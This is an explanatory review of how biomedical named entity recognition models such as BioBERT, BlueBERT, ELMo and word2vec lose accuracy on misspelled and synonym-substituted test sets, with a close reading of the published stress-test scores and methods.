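# Robustness of biomedical named entity recognition to spelling errors and medical synonyms

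## What is biomedical named entity recognition, and which models are tested?

Biomedical named entity recognition (NER) is the task of finding the names of given types of things, such as diseases, chemicals or genes, in medical or scientific text. It is usually an early step in automatically extracting facts from the literature. For example, a program that collects drug side effects from journal abstracts has to find the drug and disease names before it can connect them. Nobody can list all the names in advance, because chemists describe new compounds every day and writers vary the hyphens, brackets and spacing in the names of old ones. A single drug can also have several names. *The CHEMDNER corpus of chemicals and drugs and its annotation principles* (Krallinger, Rabal and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the diabetes drug troglitazone, which also has the brand name Rezulin and a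 systematic chemical name of about ninety characters.

Language models with biomedical training do this task well on the standard test collections, which consist of published abstracts. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings*, Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2021) tested nine models on three collections after adding typing errors to the test sentences or replacing disease names with synonyms. The models' scores fell sharply on the altered sentences.

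### Labels and scores

The models in that study label every token (a word or a punctuation mark). Under the IOB2 scheme, B marks the first token of a name, I marks each later token in the same name, and O marks every token outside a name.

| Token | Lithium | caused | nephrogenic | diabetes | insipidus | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | B-Chemical | O | B-Disease | I-Disease | I-Disease | O |

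The first word of every name gets the tag B, even in a one-word name, so adjacent names remain distinct. In a dataset that labels only diseases, "Lithium" gets the tag O.

Scoring works on whole names, which Kim and Kang (2021), in *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?*, describe as the convention in the field. A prediction counts as correct only if its first token, its last token and its type all agree with what the human annotators marked. Precision is the share of predicted names that are correct. Recall is the share of true names that the model found. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

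F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the annotators marked 10 names in a text and the model marked 9, 8 of which match exactly. Precision is 8/9, or .889. Recall is 8/10, or .800. F1 is .842.

Suppose the ninth prediction was "diabetes insipidus" where the annotators had marked "nephrogenic diabetes insipidus". Because the two don't match exactly, the error counts as both a false alarm, which lowers precision, and a miss, which lowers recall. With the correct boundary, the model would have had all 9 predictions correct and 9 of the 10 true names found, for an F1 of .947. If it had marked nothing there, its precision would have been perfect and its F1 .889. The boundary error gives an F1 of .842, which is lower than if the model had marked nothing.

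This strictness matters for stress tests because a model can lose all credit for a three-word name over an error in one word. Near misses are common even on unaltered text. In *A Unified Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Framework with Large Language Models*, Lv, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that 65.2% of a fine-tuned language model's wrong predictions on a Chinese medical collection partly overlapped a true name. About half of the boundary errors were within two tokens of the correct boundary.

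### From word lists to encoders

Each model in the study by Araujo and colleagues has two components. One, pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text, turns words into vectors (lists of numbers). The other learns from annotated sentences how to assign labels.

Word2vec, which Google researchers published in 2013, is the oldest of the three families. It stores one vector for each word in a fixed list, computed from the words that tend to occur nearby. A word's vector is the same in every sentence, so "cold" has the same vector whether it means the illness or the temperature. A misspelled word is usually missing from the list, in which case the labelling component can use only the neighbouring words.

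ELMo, from 2018, takes the characters of a word as input, so it doesn't need a fixed list of known words. It then runs recurrent networks over the sentence in both directions, so the word's final vector also depends on its context.

BERT, which Google released later the same year, is a Transformer encoder, a network that computes a vector for each token from all the tokens around it. Its developers trained it mainly by hiding some of the words in a text and having it predict them. A subword tokenizer first splits rarer words into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so a misspelling can change the pieces that BERT receives.

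Araujo and colleagues tested a general-purpose version of each model family alongside two specialist versions. For word2vec and ELMo, one specialist version was trained on PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, and the other on 1.1 billion words of chemical patents. For BERT, the specialist versions were two biomedical descendants, BioBERT and BlueBERT. The researchers fine-tuned the BERT models directly for labelling, but fed the word2vec and ELMo vectors into a separate recurrent labelling network, a biLSTM-CRF. A difference between ELMo and BERT under noise could therefore come from the labelling component as well as from how each model represents words.

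A group at Korea University made BioBERT by continuing to train Google's BERT on biomedical text. Panahi (2025) reports in *OpenMed NER* that this text contained 4.5 billion tokens from PubMed abstracts and 13.5 billion from full-text articles, while Araujo and colleagues report 4.3 billion words for the abstracts. The US National Institutes of Health also built BlueBERT from BERT, and the version in the stress tests was trained on a further 4 billion words of PubMed abstracts. Both models kept BERT's vocabulary, which Google had built from general English, because BERT's existing weights are tied to the word pieces in that vocabulary.

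Two other encoders, SciBERT and PubMedBERT, have their own vocabularies. The Allen Institute for AI trained SciBERT from scratch on scientific papers, mostly biomedical and the rest from computer science, and built its vocabulary from the same papers. Microsoft researchers trained PubMedBERT from scratch on PubMed alone, about 3.1 billion tokens by Panahi's count, and built its vocabulary from that text. Neither was among the nine models in the 2021 stress tests. They matter because their vocabularies may keep a long drug name whole where BERT's breaks it into many fragments.

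### Three collections of abstracts

The organisers of BioCreative V, a text-mining challenge, created the BC5CDR corpus to support the search for diseases caused by chemicals. Annotators marked the names of both chemicals and diseases, and researchers usually score the two separately. NCBI-Disease covers only diseases, while BC4CHEMD covers only chemicals and is the same collection as the CHEMDNER corpus of Krallinger and colleagues.

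| Collection | Names marked | Abstracts (training / development / test) | Tokens | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | chemicals, diseases | 1,500 (500 / 500 / 500) | 297,019 | 15,935 chemical, 12,850 disease |
| NCBI-Disease | diseases | 793 (593 / 100 / 100) | 169,561 | 6,892 |
| BC4CHEMD | chemicals | 10,000 (3,500 / 3,500 / 3,000) | 2,092,491 | 84,355 |

The token counts come from *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?* (Leaman, Islamaj and Lu, 2026). The BC5CDR mention counts are sums over the three splits in *Sieve-based coreference resolution enhances semi-supervised learning model for chemical-induced disease relation extraction*. The papers on *DNorm* and *tmChem*, two programs that link disease and chemical names to database entries, give the splits for the other two collections.

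The NCBI-Disease test set is small enough for chance to affect scores noticeably. It has 960 mentions in 100 abstracts, so finding ten more or fewer mentions changes recall by about .01.

The two disease collections also differ in their dates and in the diseases they mention most. Leaman and colleagues found that 90.8% of the NCBI-Disease abstracts date from before 2000 and that congenital and hereditary diseases are the largest group of mentions, at 23%. BC5CDR covers 1968 to 2016 and 703 journals. Its most common disease groups are general pathological conditions and cardiovascular disease, as expected in a collection about drug side effects. A model's "disease" score on one collection is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on the other. None of the three collections contains hospital notes.

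Human annotators did not fully agree on these texts either. The *DNorm* paper reports 87.5% agreement between annotators on NCBI-Disease, and Krallinger and colleagues report 91% on the chemicals in their corpus. Agreement percentages and F1 are different measures and can be compared only loosely, but the figures suggest that a model scoring around .90 on clean text has little room to improve, and that some of any further gain may come from learning one annotation team's habits.

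### Clean scores, 2021 to 2026

Papers print F1 either as a fraction or multiplied by 100. The figures below are fractions, all from unaltered test sentences.

| Model | BC5CDR chemicals | BC5CDR diseases | NCBI-Disease | BC4CHEMD | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (PubMed) | .873 | .788 | .827 | .846 | Araujo and colleagues |
| ELMo (PubMed) | .923 | .845 | .869 | .915 | Araujo and colleagues |
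| BERT | .887 | .816 | .771 | .808 | Araujo and colleagues |
| BlueBERT | .901 | .838 | .773 | .820 | Araujo and colleagues |
| BioBERT | .937 | .863 | .887 | .919 | Araujo and colleagues |
| BlueBERT | .928 | .844 | .876 | – | Kim and Kang |
| PubMedBERT | .931 | .852 | .877 | – | Kim and Kang |
| OpenMed NER | .961 | .912 | .911 | .954 | Panahi |

Published scores for BERT and BlueBERT on NCBI-Disease differ even before any stress test. Araujo and colleagues measured BlueBERT at .773 and plain BERT at .771, both below word2vec, while Kim and Kang measured them at .876 and .856 in the same year. The two groups' scores for BioBERT are almost identical (.887 and .886), so the difference probably does not come from the collection or the scoring. Araujo and colleagues may have trained BERT and BlueBERT in a way that lowered their scores. Their paper does not explain the low scores, which also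 affect comparisons of BioBERT with BlueBERT under noise.

By 2025 most new work on these collections had moved to large language models, which generate text and so usually write out the names they find instead of labelling tokens. When fine-tuned on the training sentences, models with 8 or 9 billion parameters score close to the earlier encoders. Lv and colleagues reached .943 on BC5CDR chemicals with the Chinese model GLM4-9B. Chen, Su and Sun (2025), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition*, report .883 on NCBI-Disease, .919 on BC5CDR chemicals and .857 on BC5CDR diseases with Qwen3-8B. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Biomedical Named Entity Recognition via Multiple Programming Languages Instruction Tuning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write its answers as Python, C++ and Java code and kept the names on which at least two versions agreed.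 They got .883 on NCBI-Disease and .933 on BC5CDR chemicals. An encoder, AIONER, had the highest NCBI-Disease score in their comparison, at .896.

Scores are much lower without fine-tuning. GPT-4, a 2023 model, scores .764 on BC5CDR chemicals in Lv and colleagues' tests and .837 in Chen and colleagues' table.

Scores for generated answers are not strictly comparable with scores for token labels. Lv and colleagues point out that most language-model methods return a name and its type without its position in the text, which is an easier task. The difference can be large for small models. In *Analysing Lightweight Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition*, Epron, Coulet and Alam (2026) trained models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on twelve answer formats. The best format, a list of names for each entity type, reached an F1 of .80 over eight collections. The three formats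 that required character positions scored below .15.

Panahi reports the highest scores in the table. OpenMed NER adapts existing encoders, including PubMedBERT, by training small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. It scores .912 on BC5CDR diseases, almost five points above BioBERT's score in the stress-test paper. However, the single-author preprint reports only one final run per collection and copies competing models' scores from other publications. Copied scores can be badly wrong. For example, Li and colleagues list BioBERT at .838 on BC5CDR chemicals, where the two 2021 papers measured .937 and .926. Panahi released the models, so others can check the figures. If they hold, scores on clean text have risen by two to five points over BioBERT since 2021; otherwise, progress on these collections has been slight.

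### What counts as a loss

A biomedical named entity recognition model is robust if it scores nearly as well on altered text as on the original, provided the changes leave the right answer clear to an informed reader. For example, a pharmacologist who reads "morphnie" in an abstract still knows that it names a chemical.

Araujo and colleagues describe their method as black-box testing, which requires no access to a model's weights or internal calculations. They also altered the text without consulting any model's output. They therefore tested all nine models on the same kinds of change, which makes the results comparable, but random changes are unlikely to be the worst possible for any given model.

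A fall in F1 can be stated in points or as a relative drop, which is the loss divided by the score on clean text. A model that falls from .90 to .60 loses 30 points, a relative drop of 33.3%. A weaker model that falls from .75 to .45 also loses 30 points, but its relative drop is 40%. Araujo and colleagues give all their percentages as relative drops.

The choice particularly affects BlueBERT. A 20-point loss on NCBI-Disease is a 25.9% drop relative to the clean score that Araujo and colleagues measured, and a 22.8% drop relative to Kim and Kang's. Some of BlueBERT's apparent fragility there could come from its low starting score.

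## How are the misspelled and synonym-substituted tests built?

Araujo and colleagues used a program to make three altered copies of each test set. One copy has keyboard noise, where a character from a neighbouring key replaces one character of a word. Another has swap noise, where two adjacent characters change places. In the third, synonyms from a medical vocabulary replace the names of diseases or chemicals.

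### From machine translation to medical text

Both kinds of misspelling come from research on machine translation. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested systems that translate French, German and Czech into English on text with five kinds of error. For swap noise, they exchanged one pair of adjacent letters in each word of four or more letters, leaving the first and last letters in place, so "noise" became "nosie". For keyboard noise, they replaced one letter in every word with a neighbouring key ("noide"). Two other kinds scrambled the letters of each word, and the last inserted real mistakes from Wikipedia edit histories and language learners' essays. One French system scored 42.5 BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, on text without added errors, 10.5 with swap noise, 8.3 with keyboard noise and 17.4 with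 the real mistakes.

The idea of a "stress test" comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In 2018, Naik and colleagues released a set of these tests, each aimed at one possible weakness, such as negation, arithmetic or spelling. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo ran them on BERT and two other Transformers, and also added Belinkov and Bisk's five kinds of error to a question-answering dataset.

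Aspillaga and colleagues' results depended heavily on how much of the text they altered. In the inference test, they misspelled one word per sentence pair, and BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 79.5%. In the question-answering test, they altered every word of the passage, and BERT's share of exactly correct answers fell from 82.5% to 33.8% with swap noise and to 23.1% with keyboard noise. The two tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. They also warned that some of their noise was far harsher than would be expected in real use.

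In April 2020, the same group adapted the method to medical text in *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks* (Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues, 2020). They kept only swap and keyboard noise, limited both to medical words, and added synonym substitution. They tested two versions of BlueBERT, one trained on PubMed abstracts and the other on both PubMed abstracts and hospital records. The test data were BC5CDR and a small collection of sentence pairs that human judges had scored for similarity. Araujo, Carvallo and Parra followed with a workshop paper in July 2020, *Adversarial Evaluation of BERT for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition*.

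The larger study of June 2021 dropped the similarity task and added the NCBI-Disease and BC4CHEMD collections and the word2vec and ELMo models. Camilo Thorne of Elsevier joined as an author. *Breaking BERT* (September 2021) cites the group's 2020 work as the only earlier study of adversarial attacks on named entity recognition.

### Choosing and misspelling the words

Araujo and colleagues first selected the words to misspell by using scispaCy, an open-source package of language-processing models for biomedical text, to find the medical words in each sentence. The selection therefore depends on a model's predictions, not on the annotators' labels.

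The 2021 study illustrates the result with this sentence: "Linoleic acid autoxidation inhibitions on all fractions were higher than that on alpha-tocopherol."

| Original | Label | Keyboard noise | Swap noise | Synonym substitution | Label after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linoleic | B-Chemical | Linoleic | Linoleic | Linoleic | B-Chemical |
| acid | I-Chemical | avid | aicd | acid | I-Chemical |
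| autoxidation | O | autoxidatiob | autoxidtaion | autoxidation | O |
| inhibitions | O | inh9bitions | inhibtiions | inhibitions | O |
| on | O | on | on | on | O |
| all | O | all | all | all | O |
| fractions | O | fractjons | fractoins | fractions | O |
| were | O | were | were | were | O |
| higher | O | higher | higher | higher | O |
| than | O | than | than | than | O |
| that | O | that | that | that | O |
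| on | O | on | on | on | O |
| alpha-tocopherol | B-Chemical | zlpha-toclpherol | aplha-tocohperol | vitamin | B-Chemical |
| – | – | – | – | E | I-Chemical |

Araujo and colleagues print the sentences without labels. The labels here follow from the IOB2 rules, assuming "alpha-tocopherol" is a single token. If the files split words at hyphens, it has three tokens, and the synonym substitution changes the labels from B, I, I to B, I.

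scispaCy's idea of a medical word is broad. It picked "inhibitions" and "fractions", yet it skipped "Linoleic", the first word of a chemical name. The example in the 2020 paper is a sentence about two mothers who took warfarin during pregnancy, and there the misspelled words include "treated". A chemical or disease name that scispaCy misses altogether stays intact in the misspelled copies, where it is as easy to read as before.

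For keyboard noise, the program picks a random character in each chosen word and replaces it with one from an adjacent key on a QWERTY keyboard. Adjacent keys include the number row, and three of the twelve keyboard errors in the two papers' example sentences put a digit into a word, as in "hea5t". A hyphenated name can receive more than one error. "Alpha-tocopherol" has one in each half, so a systematic chemical name with several hyphens may receive several.

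For swap noise, the program exchanges a random pair of adjacent characters. Neither paper mentions Belinkov and Bisk's exemption for first and last letters, but the examples suggest that the group kept it. All twelve swaps in the two example sentences leave the first and last letters in place, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the program chose at random from all the pairs in those words. The exemption would also leave words of two or three letters unchanged, which would help explain why swap noise alters slightly fewer tokens than keyboard noise.

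Misspelling a word doesn't change the number of tokens, so the labels stay the same. For example, a model still has to label both words of "Linoleic avid" as one chemical.

### Replacing names with synonyms

Synonym substitution targets only chemicals and diseases. Araujo and colleagues (2020) use spaCy models to identify these entities in each sentence, then look them up in UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies that groups different names for the same concept. They do this through PyMedTermino, a Python module that Lamy, Venot and Duclos present as a common interface to several medical terminologies. Its documentation lists full-text search and access to synonyms among its features.

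The program asks for the most similar or related term. If the lookup returns one, the program puts it in place of the original; otherwise the original stays. The papers give these examples:

| Original | Substitute |
|---|---|
| alpha-tocopherol | vitamin E |
| warfarin | potassium warfarin |
| morphine | morphine sulfate |
| stomach neoplasm | stomach tumor |
| arrhythmia | heart conduction disorder |

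A search for "related" terms is wider than a search for synonyms. Morphine sulfate, for instance, is a salt of morphine and not simply another name for it.

A synonym can have more words than the term it replaces, so Araujo and colleagues adjusted the labels to match. "Arrhythmia" has the single label B-Disease, while "heart conduction disorder" needs B-Disease followed by two I-Disease labels. Without the adjustment, every later label in the sentence would be on the wrong word.

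The adjustment keeps the answer key correct, but the longer name is harder for a model to get right. Under exact matching, a model that marks only "heart conduction" gets no credit, whereas it couldn't have cut short the one-word name "arrhythmia". The synonym test therefore changes the length of some names as well as their wording, and either change may explain a lower score.

### How much of the text changes

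The 2021 study reports the share of tokens changed in each altered test set. It also gives the number of annotated sentences, presumably those with at least one name of the relevant type.

| Test set | Sentences (annotated) | Tokens | Keyboard noise | Swap noise | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR chemicals | 4,797 (1,706) | 129,547 | 36.1% | 33.2% | 6.5% |
| BC5CDR diseases | 4,797 (1,955) | 129,547 | 36.1% | 33.2% | 9.9% |
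| BC4CHEMD | 26,363 (13,935) | 792,369 | 37.6% | 33.9% | 5.3% |
| NCBI-Disease | 939 (401) | 25,397 | 37.5% | 33.3% | 8.6% |

The group altered the training sets in the same way for adversarial training. The shares in the training sets are within one percentage point of those in the test sets, and the highest is 10.6%, for disease synonyms.

Most of the noise falls outside the names. In the BC5CDR test set, keyboard noise alters about 46,800 tokens. A third of the corpus, the size of the test set, has about 9,600 chemical and disease mentions. That is almost five misspelled tokens per mention, and few names have that many tokens. About 64% of the sentences have no annotated chemical. Noise in those sentences can't make a model miss a chemical, though it can cause false positives.

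A model's score may fall under noise because it fails to recognise the misspelled name or because it loses the help of the words around it. The study cannot separate these causes because it never applies noise to only the names or only the other words. Synonym substitution leaves most of the surrounding text intact, so it is closer to a test of the names alone. Comparing a model's keyboard score with its synonym score does not show which kind of change is worse per altered word, because the two tests alter different numbers of tokens. On BC5CDR chemicals, keyboard noise alters more than five times as many as synonym substitution.

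The noise shares for BC5CDR are identical in the chemical and disease versions, which suggests that both use the same misspelled text with different labels. If so, both contain the same amount of noise. This casts doubt on the 2020 proposal by Araujo and colleagues that scores fell further on diseases because the collection has more annotated diseases than chemicals, and so more noise. Contrary to their explanation, BC5CDR also has more chemical mentions than disease mentions.

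The synonym shares are harder to interpret. The 9.9% for BC5CDR diseases is about 12,800 tokens, or three for each of roughly 4,300 disease mentions, which would be long for an average disease name. The figure for chemicals is about 1.6 tokens per mention. The disease count may include the words of the substitutes, which tend to be longer than the originals, or the program may have replaced some words that the annotators had not marked. The study doesn't report how many mentions changed, which would be more useful to know because a name without a substitute is no harder to recognize than before.

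### Details missing from the papers

Neither the 2020 paper nor the 2021 study explains whether a given name always receives the same substitute. Araujo and colleagues released the altered files in a public repository, ialab-puc/BioNLP-StressTest, but in its README they explain only that the files use IOB2 labels and that "ST" in a folder name marks a stress test.

A search for the single most similar term would presumably return the same result every time, so each "arrhythmia" would become "heart conduction disorder". A few unusual substitutes for common diseases could then account for much of a model's drop in performance. A model trained on altered text could also memorise the pairs, because the program altered the training sentences with the same lookup. This is easy to check by matching the original and altered sentences in the released files and counting the different substitutes for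 each name.

It is also unclear whether the program looks up whole names or single words. Either method could have turned "stomach neoplasm" into "stomach tumor." The difference matters most for diseases, whose names often have several words, because replacing words one at a time can produce combinations that aren't in any vocabulary.

Anyone rebuilding the synonym sets also needs to know which edition of UMLS the group used, because a different edition could return different names. The papers don't give the edition. PyMedTermino comes without the contents of UMLS, which users have to obtain separately, as Lamy notes on the module's download page.

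The misspellings are random, but the study appears to use only one version of each noisy test set. Araujo and colleagues trained every model ten times and report the standard deviation of the scores, which measures variation between training runs on the same test sentences. It doesn't include how much the scores would vary with another random set of misspellings, which could matter on the small NCBI-Disease test set.

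Finally, the two papers report one pair of scores in opposite order. For the PubMed version of BlueBERT on BC5CDR chemicals, the 2020 paper reports an F1 of .708 with keyboard noise and .583 with swap noise, while the 2021 study reports .583 with keyboard noise and .708 with swap noise. BlueBERT's other six scores on BC5CDR are identical in the two papers, so the test files are probably the same and one paper has the two labels reversed. The other BlueBERT model in the 2020 paper scored .578 with keyboard noise and .728 with swap noise, which fits the order in the 2021 study.

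## How much does recognition get worse?

In a 2021 study by Araujo and colleagues, all nine models score lower on every altered test set than on the clean one. Results are worst on BC5CDR diseases, where BioBERT's F1 falls from .863 on the clean test set to .473 with swap noise, .407 with keyboard noise and .366 with synonyms. Across the study, relative drops range from 9% (an ELMo model on chemicals with keyboard noise) to 84% (word2vec on diseases with either kind of misspelling).

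The group ran the experiment on four tasks: BC5CDR chemicals, BC5CDR diseases, BC4CHEMD and NCBI-Disease. For each task, they trained every model on clean text ten times, using a different random seed each time. Each run lasted 15 epochs (passes through the training data) and used default settings without tuning. The table gives the mean F1 over the ten runs for four of the nine models. BioELMo is the ELMo version trained on PubMed.

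| Setting | Model | Clean | Keyboard | Swap | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR chemicals | BioBERT | .937 | .745 | .635 | .770 |
| | BlueBERT | .901 | .583 | .708 | .739 |
| | BioELMo | .923 | .838 | .726 | .757 |
| | word2vec (PubMed) | .873 | .231 | .238 | .719 |
| BC5CDR diseases | BioBERT | .863 | .407 | .473 | .366 |
| | BlueBERT | .838 | .368 | .441 | .362 |
| | BioELMo | .845 | .656 | .482 | .408 |
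| | word2vec (PubMed) | .788 | .132 | .133 | .351 |
| BC4CHEMD | BioBERT | .919 | .585 | .675 | .678 |
| | BlueBERT | .820 | .472 | .570 | .607 |
| | BioELMo | .915 | .770 | .634 | .668 |
| | word2vec (PubMed) | .846 | .233 | .244 | .589 |
| NCBI-Disease | BioBERT | .887 | .483 | .628 | .683 |
| | BlueBERT | .773 | .332 | .438 | .615 |
| | BioELMo | .869 | .711 | .543 | .677 |
| | word2vec (PubMed) | .827 | .284 | .292 | .596 |

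Random variation between training runs can't explain losses this large. BioBERT's standard deviation over the ten runs never exceeds .011, and the largest for any model is .034. Small differences between models are less certain. For example, BioBERT and BlueBERT score .366 and .362 on BC5CDR diseases with synonyms, and both have a standard deviation of .007.

### Average losses by model

Araujo and colleagues report that the two biomedical BERT encoders had average relative drops of 43.1% with keyboard noise, 34.3% with swap noise and 30.8% with synonyms. The next table gives the average for each model, calculated from the published scores as the mean of its four relative drops.

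| Model | Keyboard | Swap | Synonyms | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 38.8% | 33.3% | 31.2% | 34.4% |
| BlueBERT | 47.7% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 37.9% |
| BERT (general) | 49.6% | 37.7% | 31.5% | 39.6% |
| BioELMo | 16.4% | 33.1% | 29.7% | 26.4% |
| ELMo (chemical patents) | 16.7% | 28.7% | 30.8% | 25.4% |
| ELMo (general) | 31.0% | 41.0% | 31.1% | 34.4% |
| word2vec (PubMed) | 73.7% | 72.9% | 32.9% | 59.8% |
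| word2vec (chemical patents) | 73.6% | 74.1% | 32.8% | 60.2% |
| word2vec (general) | 71.2% | 72.0% | 35.7% | 59.6% |

The models differ greatly in how well they handle misspellings. Word2vec loses almost three quarters of its score, while the two specialist ELMo models lose about a sixth with keyboard noise. But with synonyms, all nine models lose between 30% and 36%, and even word2vec does about as well as BioBERT. The synonym loss therefore seems to depend mostly on the test or on the training sentences, which were the same for every model.

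Araujo and colleagues conclude that the general-purpose models are more fragile than the biomedical ones. This is clearly true of ELMo, whose general version loses 34.4% on average against about 26% for the biomedical versions. The difference is small for BERT, where the general model loses 39.6% and BlueBERT 37.9%. The general version of word2vec scores lower on unaltered text than the biomedical version, but loses about the same share of its score. Biomedical pretraining still gives higher absolute scores on most of the altered sets.

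The group also suggests that BioBERT is more robust than BlueBERT because its training text was larger and more varied, but the evidence for this is weak. The two models' average drops differ by 3.5 percentage points, and more than half of that comes from NCBI-Disease, where BlueBERT's clean score is suspiciously low. Plain BERT's clean score on that dataset is also about seven points below the .843 reported in *The Effects of In-domain Corpus Size on pre-training BERT* (2022). On the two BC5CDR settings, where BlueBERT's clean scores are more plausible, its average drop is only about 1.5 percentage points larger than BioBERT's.

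### Diseases and chemicals

BC5CDR diseases are the hardest setting for all nine models. BC5CDR chemicals are the easiest for the six BERT and ELMo models, even though both settings use the same abstracts.

The published averages understate the difference between diseases and chemicals. Araujo and colleagues report an average drop of 37.7% for BC5CDR diseases and 16.1% for BC5CDR chemicals. They give these figures after discussing the two biomedical BERT encoders, but the scores in their table work out to drops of about 53% for diseases and 24% for chemicals for those models. No average over the models could produce 37.7% for diseases, because even the least affected model, the ELMo trained on chemical patents, loses 38.3% over the three tests. The figure may come from an earlier set of results or from a calculation error, but the drop is larger for diseases than for chemicals in both the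 text and the table.

The researchers offer two explanations for the large synonym losses on BC5CDR diseases. One is that the program changed slightly more words there than in the other settings, with 9.9% of tokens changed, compared with 8.6% in NCBI-Disease. This can't account for much of the difference in losses, because BioBERT's score falls by 58% on BC5CDR diseases and 23% on NCBI-Disease.

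Their other explanation is that disease substitutes tend to be longer than the original names and look different from them, whereas chemical substitutes often keep the original word, as in "morphine sulfate". This fits the gap between diseases and chemicals in BC5CDR, but it doesn't explain why recognition drops so much less on NCBI-Disease, where the program also replaced disease names. Either the substitutes in the two disease collections differ, or the models have already learned more of those in NCBI-Disease. Comparing the two lists of substitutes in the released files would be a good first check.

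### Missed names and false alarms

Two models with the same F1 can fail in different ways. Araujo and colleagues (2020) report both precision and recall for BlueBERT on BC5CDR, so readers can distinguish the names it missed from the ones it marked wrongly.

On diseases, BlueBERT has almost the same F1 with keyboard noise (.368) as with synonyms (.362). With keyboard noise its precision is .543 and its recall .278, while with synonyms they are .337 and .390. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of names the model marked for each true name:

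marked / true = (correct / true) ÷ (correct / marked) = recall / precision

With keyboard noise, the model marked about half as many disease names as the text contains (.278 / .543 = .51). The table below gives the results per 100 true disease names.

| Test set | Precision | Recall | Names marked | Correct | Wrong | True names not matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | .832 | .844 | 101 | 84 | 17 | 16 |
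| Keyboard noise | .543 | .278 | 51 | 28 | 23 | 72 |
| Swap noise | .636 | .337 | 53 | 34 | 19 | 66 |
| Synonyms | .337 | .390 | 116 | 39 | 77 | 61 |

With misspellings, BlueBERT mostly stops marking diseases, while wrong marks rise only a little, from 17 to at most 23. With synonyms, it marks more names than the text contains, and two thirds of them are wrong. The second BlueBERT model in the 2020 paper, which also trained on hospital records, behaves the same way. For every 100 names in the text, it marks 52 with keyboard noise and 115 with synonyms.

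If such a model were used to build a database from misspelled text, the database would have many gaps, but more than half of its entries would be correct. Text with unfamiliar synonyms would produce so many wrong entries that a curator would have to check every entry.

Some of the 77 wrong marks are probably partly right, such as a mark that covers only part of a long substitute. Others may be real disease names that the program inserted where the annotators had marked nothing. The 2020 paper gives only totals, so readers can't tell how common either case is.

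The failures are milder on chemicals, and precision and recall stay closer together. With synonyms, BlueBERT's precision is .730 and its recall is .748, so it marks about as many names as the text contains. With misspellings, it marks more than 90 chemicals for every 100 in the text. BlueBERT's tendency to mark too few names in misspelled text is therefore specific to diseases.

### BioBERT's errors label by label

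In the 2021 study, Araujo and colleagues also examined which labels BioBERT confuses. They compared its B, I and O labels with the correct ones on BC5CDR and averaged the results for chemicals and diseases.

On clean text, the most common confusion was between I (inside a name) and O (outside a name), at 32% of cases, which happens when the model gets the edge of a name wrong. With keyboard noise, the most common was between B (the first word of a name) and O, at 16.6% of cases. The same mistake made up 15% with swap noise. A model that labels the first word of a name O has often missed the whole name, which fits BlueBERT's low recall on misspelled diseases. In all conditions, BioBERT also tended to wrongly label numbers and strings of special characters as parts of names. The paper doesn't explain whether these percentages are shares of all errors or of all tokens with a given label.

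The researchers report lower error rates for synonyms than for the two kinds of misspelling. They suggest that the substitutes resemble the original names, as when "stomach neoplasm" becomes "stomach tumor". These claims are hard to reconcile with BioBERT's F1 of .366 on diseases with synonyms, its lowest score in the study, and with the researchers' own argument that disease substitutes look unlike the originals.

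Averaging over chemicals and diseases doesn't resolve the conflict. BioBERT's mean F1 over the two BC5CDR settings is .568 with synonyms, .576 with keyboard noise and .554 with swap noise. If label errors became more common as F1 fell, they would be about equally common in all three tests.

A more likely explanation is that counting labels gives partial credit and F1 doesn't. If a model labels the first two words of "heart conduction disorder" correctly but misses the third, it gets two of three labels right, but F1 counts the whole name as missed. Partial credit can raise scores a lot even on clean text. *Fine-Tuning Large Neural Language Models for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that PubMedBERT scores .878 on NCBI-Disease with exact matching and .952 when any overlap with the true name counts as correct. Models have more chances to be partly right when the substitutes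 are longer.

False alarms may also be hard to see in this kind of analysis. If BioBERT made as many as BlueBERT, it would mark about 3,300 false disease names in the BC5CDR test set. The set has roughly 120,000 tokens outside disease names, so less than 3% of them would be wrongly labeled as the start of one. This rate would look small in a table that divides errors by the number of tokens with each correct label, even though that many false alarms would ruin precision.

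Both explanations are inferences from the published numbers. Rescoring BioBERT's predictions on the synonym set with overlaps counted as correct would show how much of the loss comes from partly correct names.

### Is ELMo more robust than BERT?

In Araujo and colleagues' tests of models trained on clean text, BioELMo loses 26.4% on average and BioBERT loses 34.4%. BioELMo also has the higher F1 in seven of the twelve comparisons on altered text, including all four with keyboard noise. Araujo and colleagues nevertheless call BioBERT the most robust model and conclude that BERT-based models are generally better prepared for altered text than ELMo-based ones. That conclusion may rest on their results after adversarial training, where BERT has a slight lead.

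The text also seems inconsistent with the table about where ELMo's advantage lies. The researchers write that ELMo was 55.3% better than BERT and word2vec with swap noise and 6.9% better with synonyms. They don't mention an advantage with keyboard noise, where ELMo's lead over BERT is by far the largest in the table.

Both percentages can be reproduced from the table by dividing the mean F1 of the two specialist ELMo models by the mean of the four specialist BERT and word2vec models in each setting, then averaging the four results. ELMo's advantage is exactly 55.3% for swap noise and 6.9% for synonyms. For keyboard noise it is 110%, which the text omits. The swap figure is high mainly because word2vec does badly. Compared with the BERT models alone, ELMo is 52% better with keyboard noise, 7% better with swap noise and 3% better with synonyms.

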